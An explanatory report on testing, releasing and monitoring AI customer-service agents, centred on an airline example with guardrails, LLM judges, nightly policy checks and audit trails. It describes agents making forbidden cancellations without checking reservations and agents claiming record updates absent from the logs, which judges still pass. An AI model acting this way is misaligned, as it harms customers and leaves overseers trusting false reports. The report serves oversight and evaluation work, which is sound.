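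A company has to decide whether to release the agent again whenever it changes the agent's model, prompt, tools or policy. Im recommends against relying only on a judge score that nobody has compared with human labels. Im also suggests running the expected-write check alongside the judge, but did not test a rule for combining them.

Im also suggests running the same tasks on each new version, applying the expected-write check again, and having people read only the episodes whose result changed. This needs no judge calls, but some results will change by chance. Im ran 50 airline tasks twice with effectively the same agent, and under gold-state scoring, seven succeeded only the first time and seven only the second. Repeating each task several times would reduce these false differences. People should also read some unchanged results, because a new version that repeats the old version's forbidden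 cancellation would not show a changed result.

Jackson and Khan of the Vector Institute, an AI research organisation, describe a similar combination of machine-verifiable checks, LLM judges and automatic nightly reports on whether results have worsened.

In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes using human experts earlier, to write difficult test scenarios, scoring guidelines and audit rules once. Software then applies them to every version of the agent. The method separates facts that anyone can verify in the trace from judges' scores. An agent that says it updated a record fails if the log contains no such call, even if every judge scored the conversation highly. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the testing software used in the study, so independent tests would be useful.

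An airline could apply the same separation in its release rule. It could reject any version that makes a forbidden write in a test, whatever its average score, and then require the corrected success rate to be no lower than before. If the rule used only an average, 20 more well-handled baggage questions could offset two new forbidden cancellations.

Version records also matter for LLM judges. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider of one of Yang's judges supplied a different model from the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the model name recorded with each call. The substitution affected 79% of the actions that should have been blocked in one test set and 32% in another, so comparing the two sets would partly have measured the change of judge.

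After testing, a company can limit harm by releasing a new version gradually. Nubank starts new versions at 1 to 5% of traffic and watches satisfaction, self-service, escalations and errors. A small release limits harm but can miss rare failures. If an airline handles 10,000 episodes a week and a new version makes a forbidden write in 1% of its episodes, releasing it to 1% of traffic would produce about one forbidden write in the first week, with a 37% chance of none. At 5% of traffic, the chance of none would be below 1%, but the airline would have about five forbidden writes to correct.

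Some companies approve releases based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in an August 2026 VentureBeat survey, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either allowed certain production changes on automated evaluation alone or were building systems to allow them within a year. The figure in July was 75%.

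Only 32% already allowed such changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards allowing them. The question was about putting code or system changes into production, so the answers don't show how many companies let an agent issue a refund without approval. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026) gives the July sample as 108. The two samples were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The August sample included more people with the final say on AI purchases, but the figure also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Machine Learning Times reports a figure of about two thirds for an earlier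 wave in June. The figure therefore rose in July before falling in August, but three small, self-selected samples are not enough to establish a trend.

The August respondents had reason to be cautious. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% said that within the past year an agent or other language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a customer-facing failure. One failure in the year was enough to count, so the figure is not the share of releases that failed.

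### The cancellation in a combined system

Suppose an airline uses all five methods, and a customer asks to cancel an uninsured economy reservation booked nine days ago. The airline has not cancelled the flight, so the agent should refuse. Instead, it calls the cancellation tool without opening the reservation.

The guardrail fetches the booking record itself and finds no grounds for cancelling. It blocks the call, logs the attempt, and returns the missing conditions to the agent so that the agent can explain the refusal to the customer. If such attempts become more frequent after a prompt change, the airline can investigate before one succeeds.

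Now suppose the guardrail's fare table contains an error. The airline introduced a new fare code last week, and an employee entered it as business class instead of economy. The guardrail wrongly allows the cancellation, the agent ends the conversation politely, and the LLM judge passes the episode.

Every night, another program compares the airline's completed cancellations with the policy. It reads the cabin class from the ticketing system, because it would make the same mistake if it used the same fare table. It therefore finds an economy booking with no grounds for cancelling and sends the episode to a reviewer. The reviewer reads it without seeing the judge's verdict and answers no to all three questions about task, policy and commitment. Staff contact the customer and restore the reservation if the seat is still available.

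Lineage shows that the guardrail's decision used version 8 of the fare table. The airline searches for other decisions that used version 8 and finds 14 more forbidden cancellations. It also finds that the agent had not opened the reservation in any of the 15 episodes. Correcting the table would fix the guardrail, but the agent would still cancel reservations without checking them.

The audit trail records who approved version 8 and when. If a customer disputes what happened, an outside auditor can check the entries against fingerprints that the airline cannot change. The airline adds the episode to its release tests, with the unchanged database as the correct result. It also records the judge's false pass and notes that the nightly program, not random sampling, selected the episode.

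If the nightly program had relied on the faulty fare table too, none of the automatic checks would have flagged these episodes. The airline would have depended on people reading a random sample to find them. If the agent made 2,000 cancellations that month and people read 100 of them, they would have a 54% chance of finding at least one of the 15 episodes.
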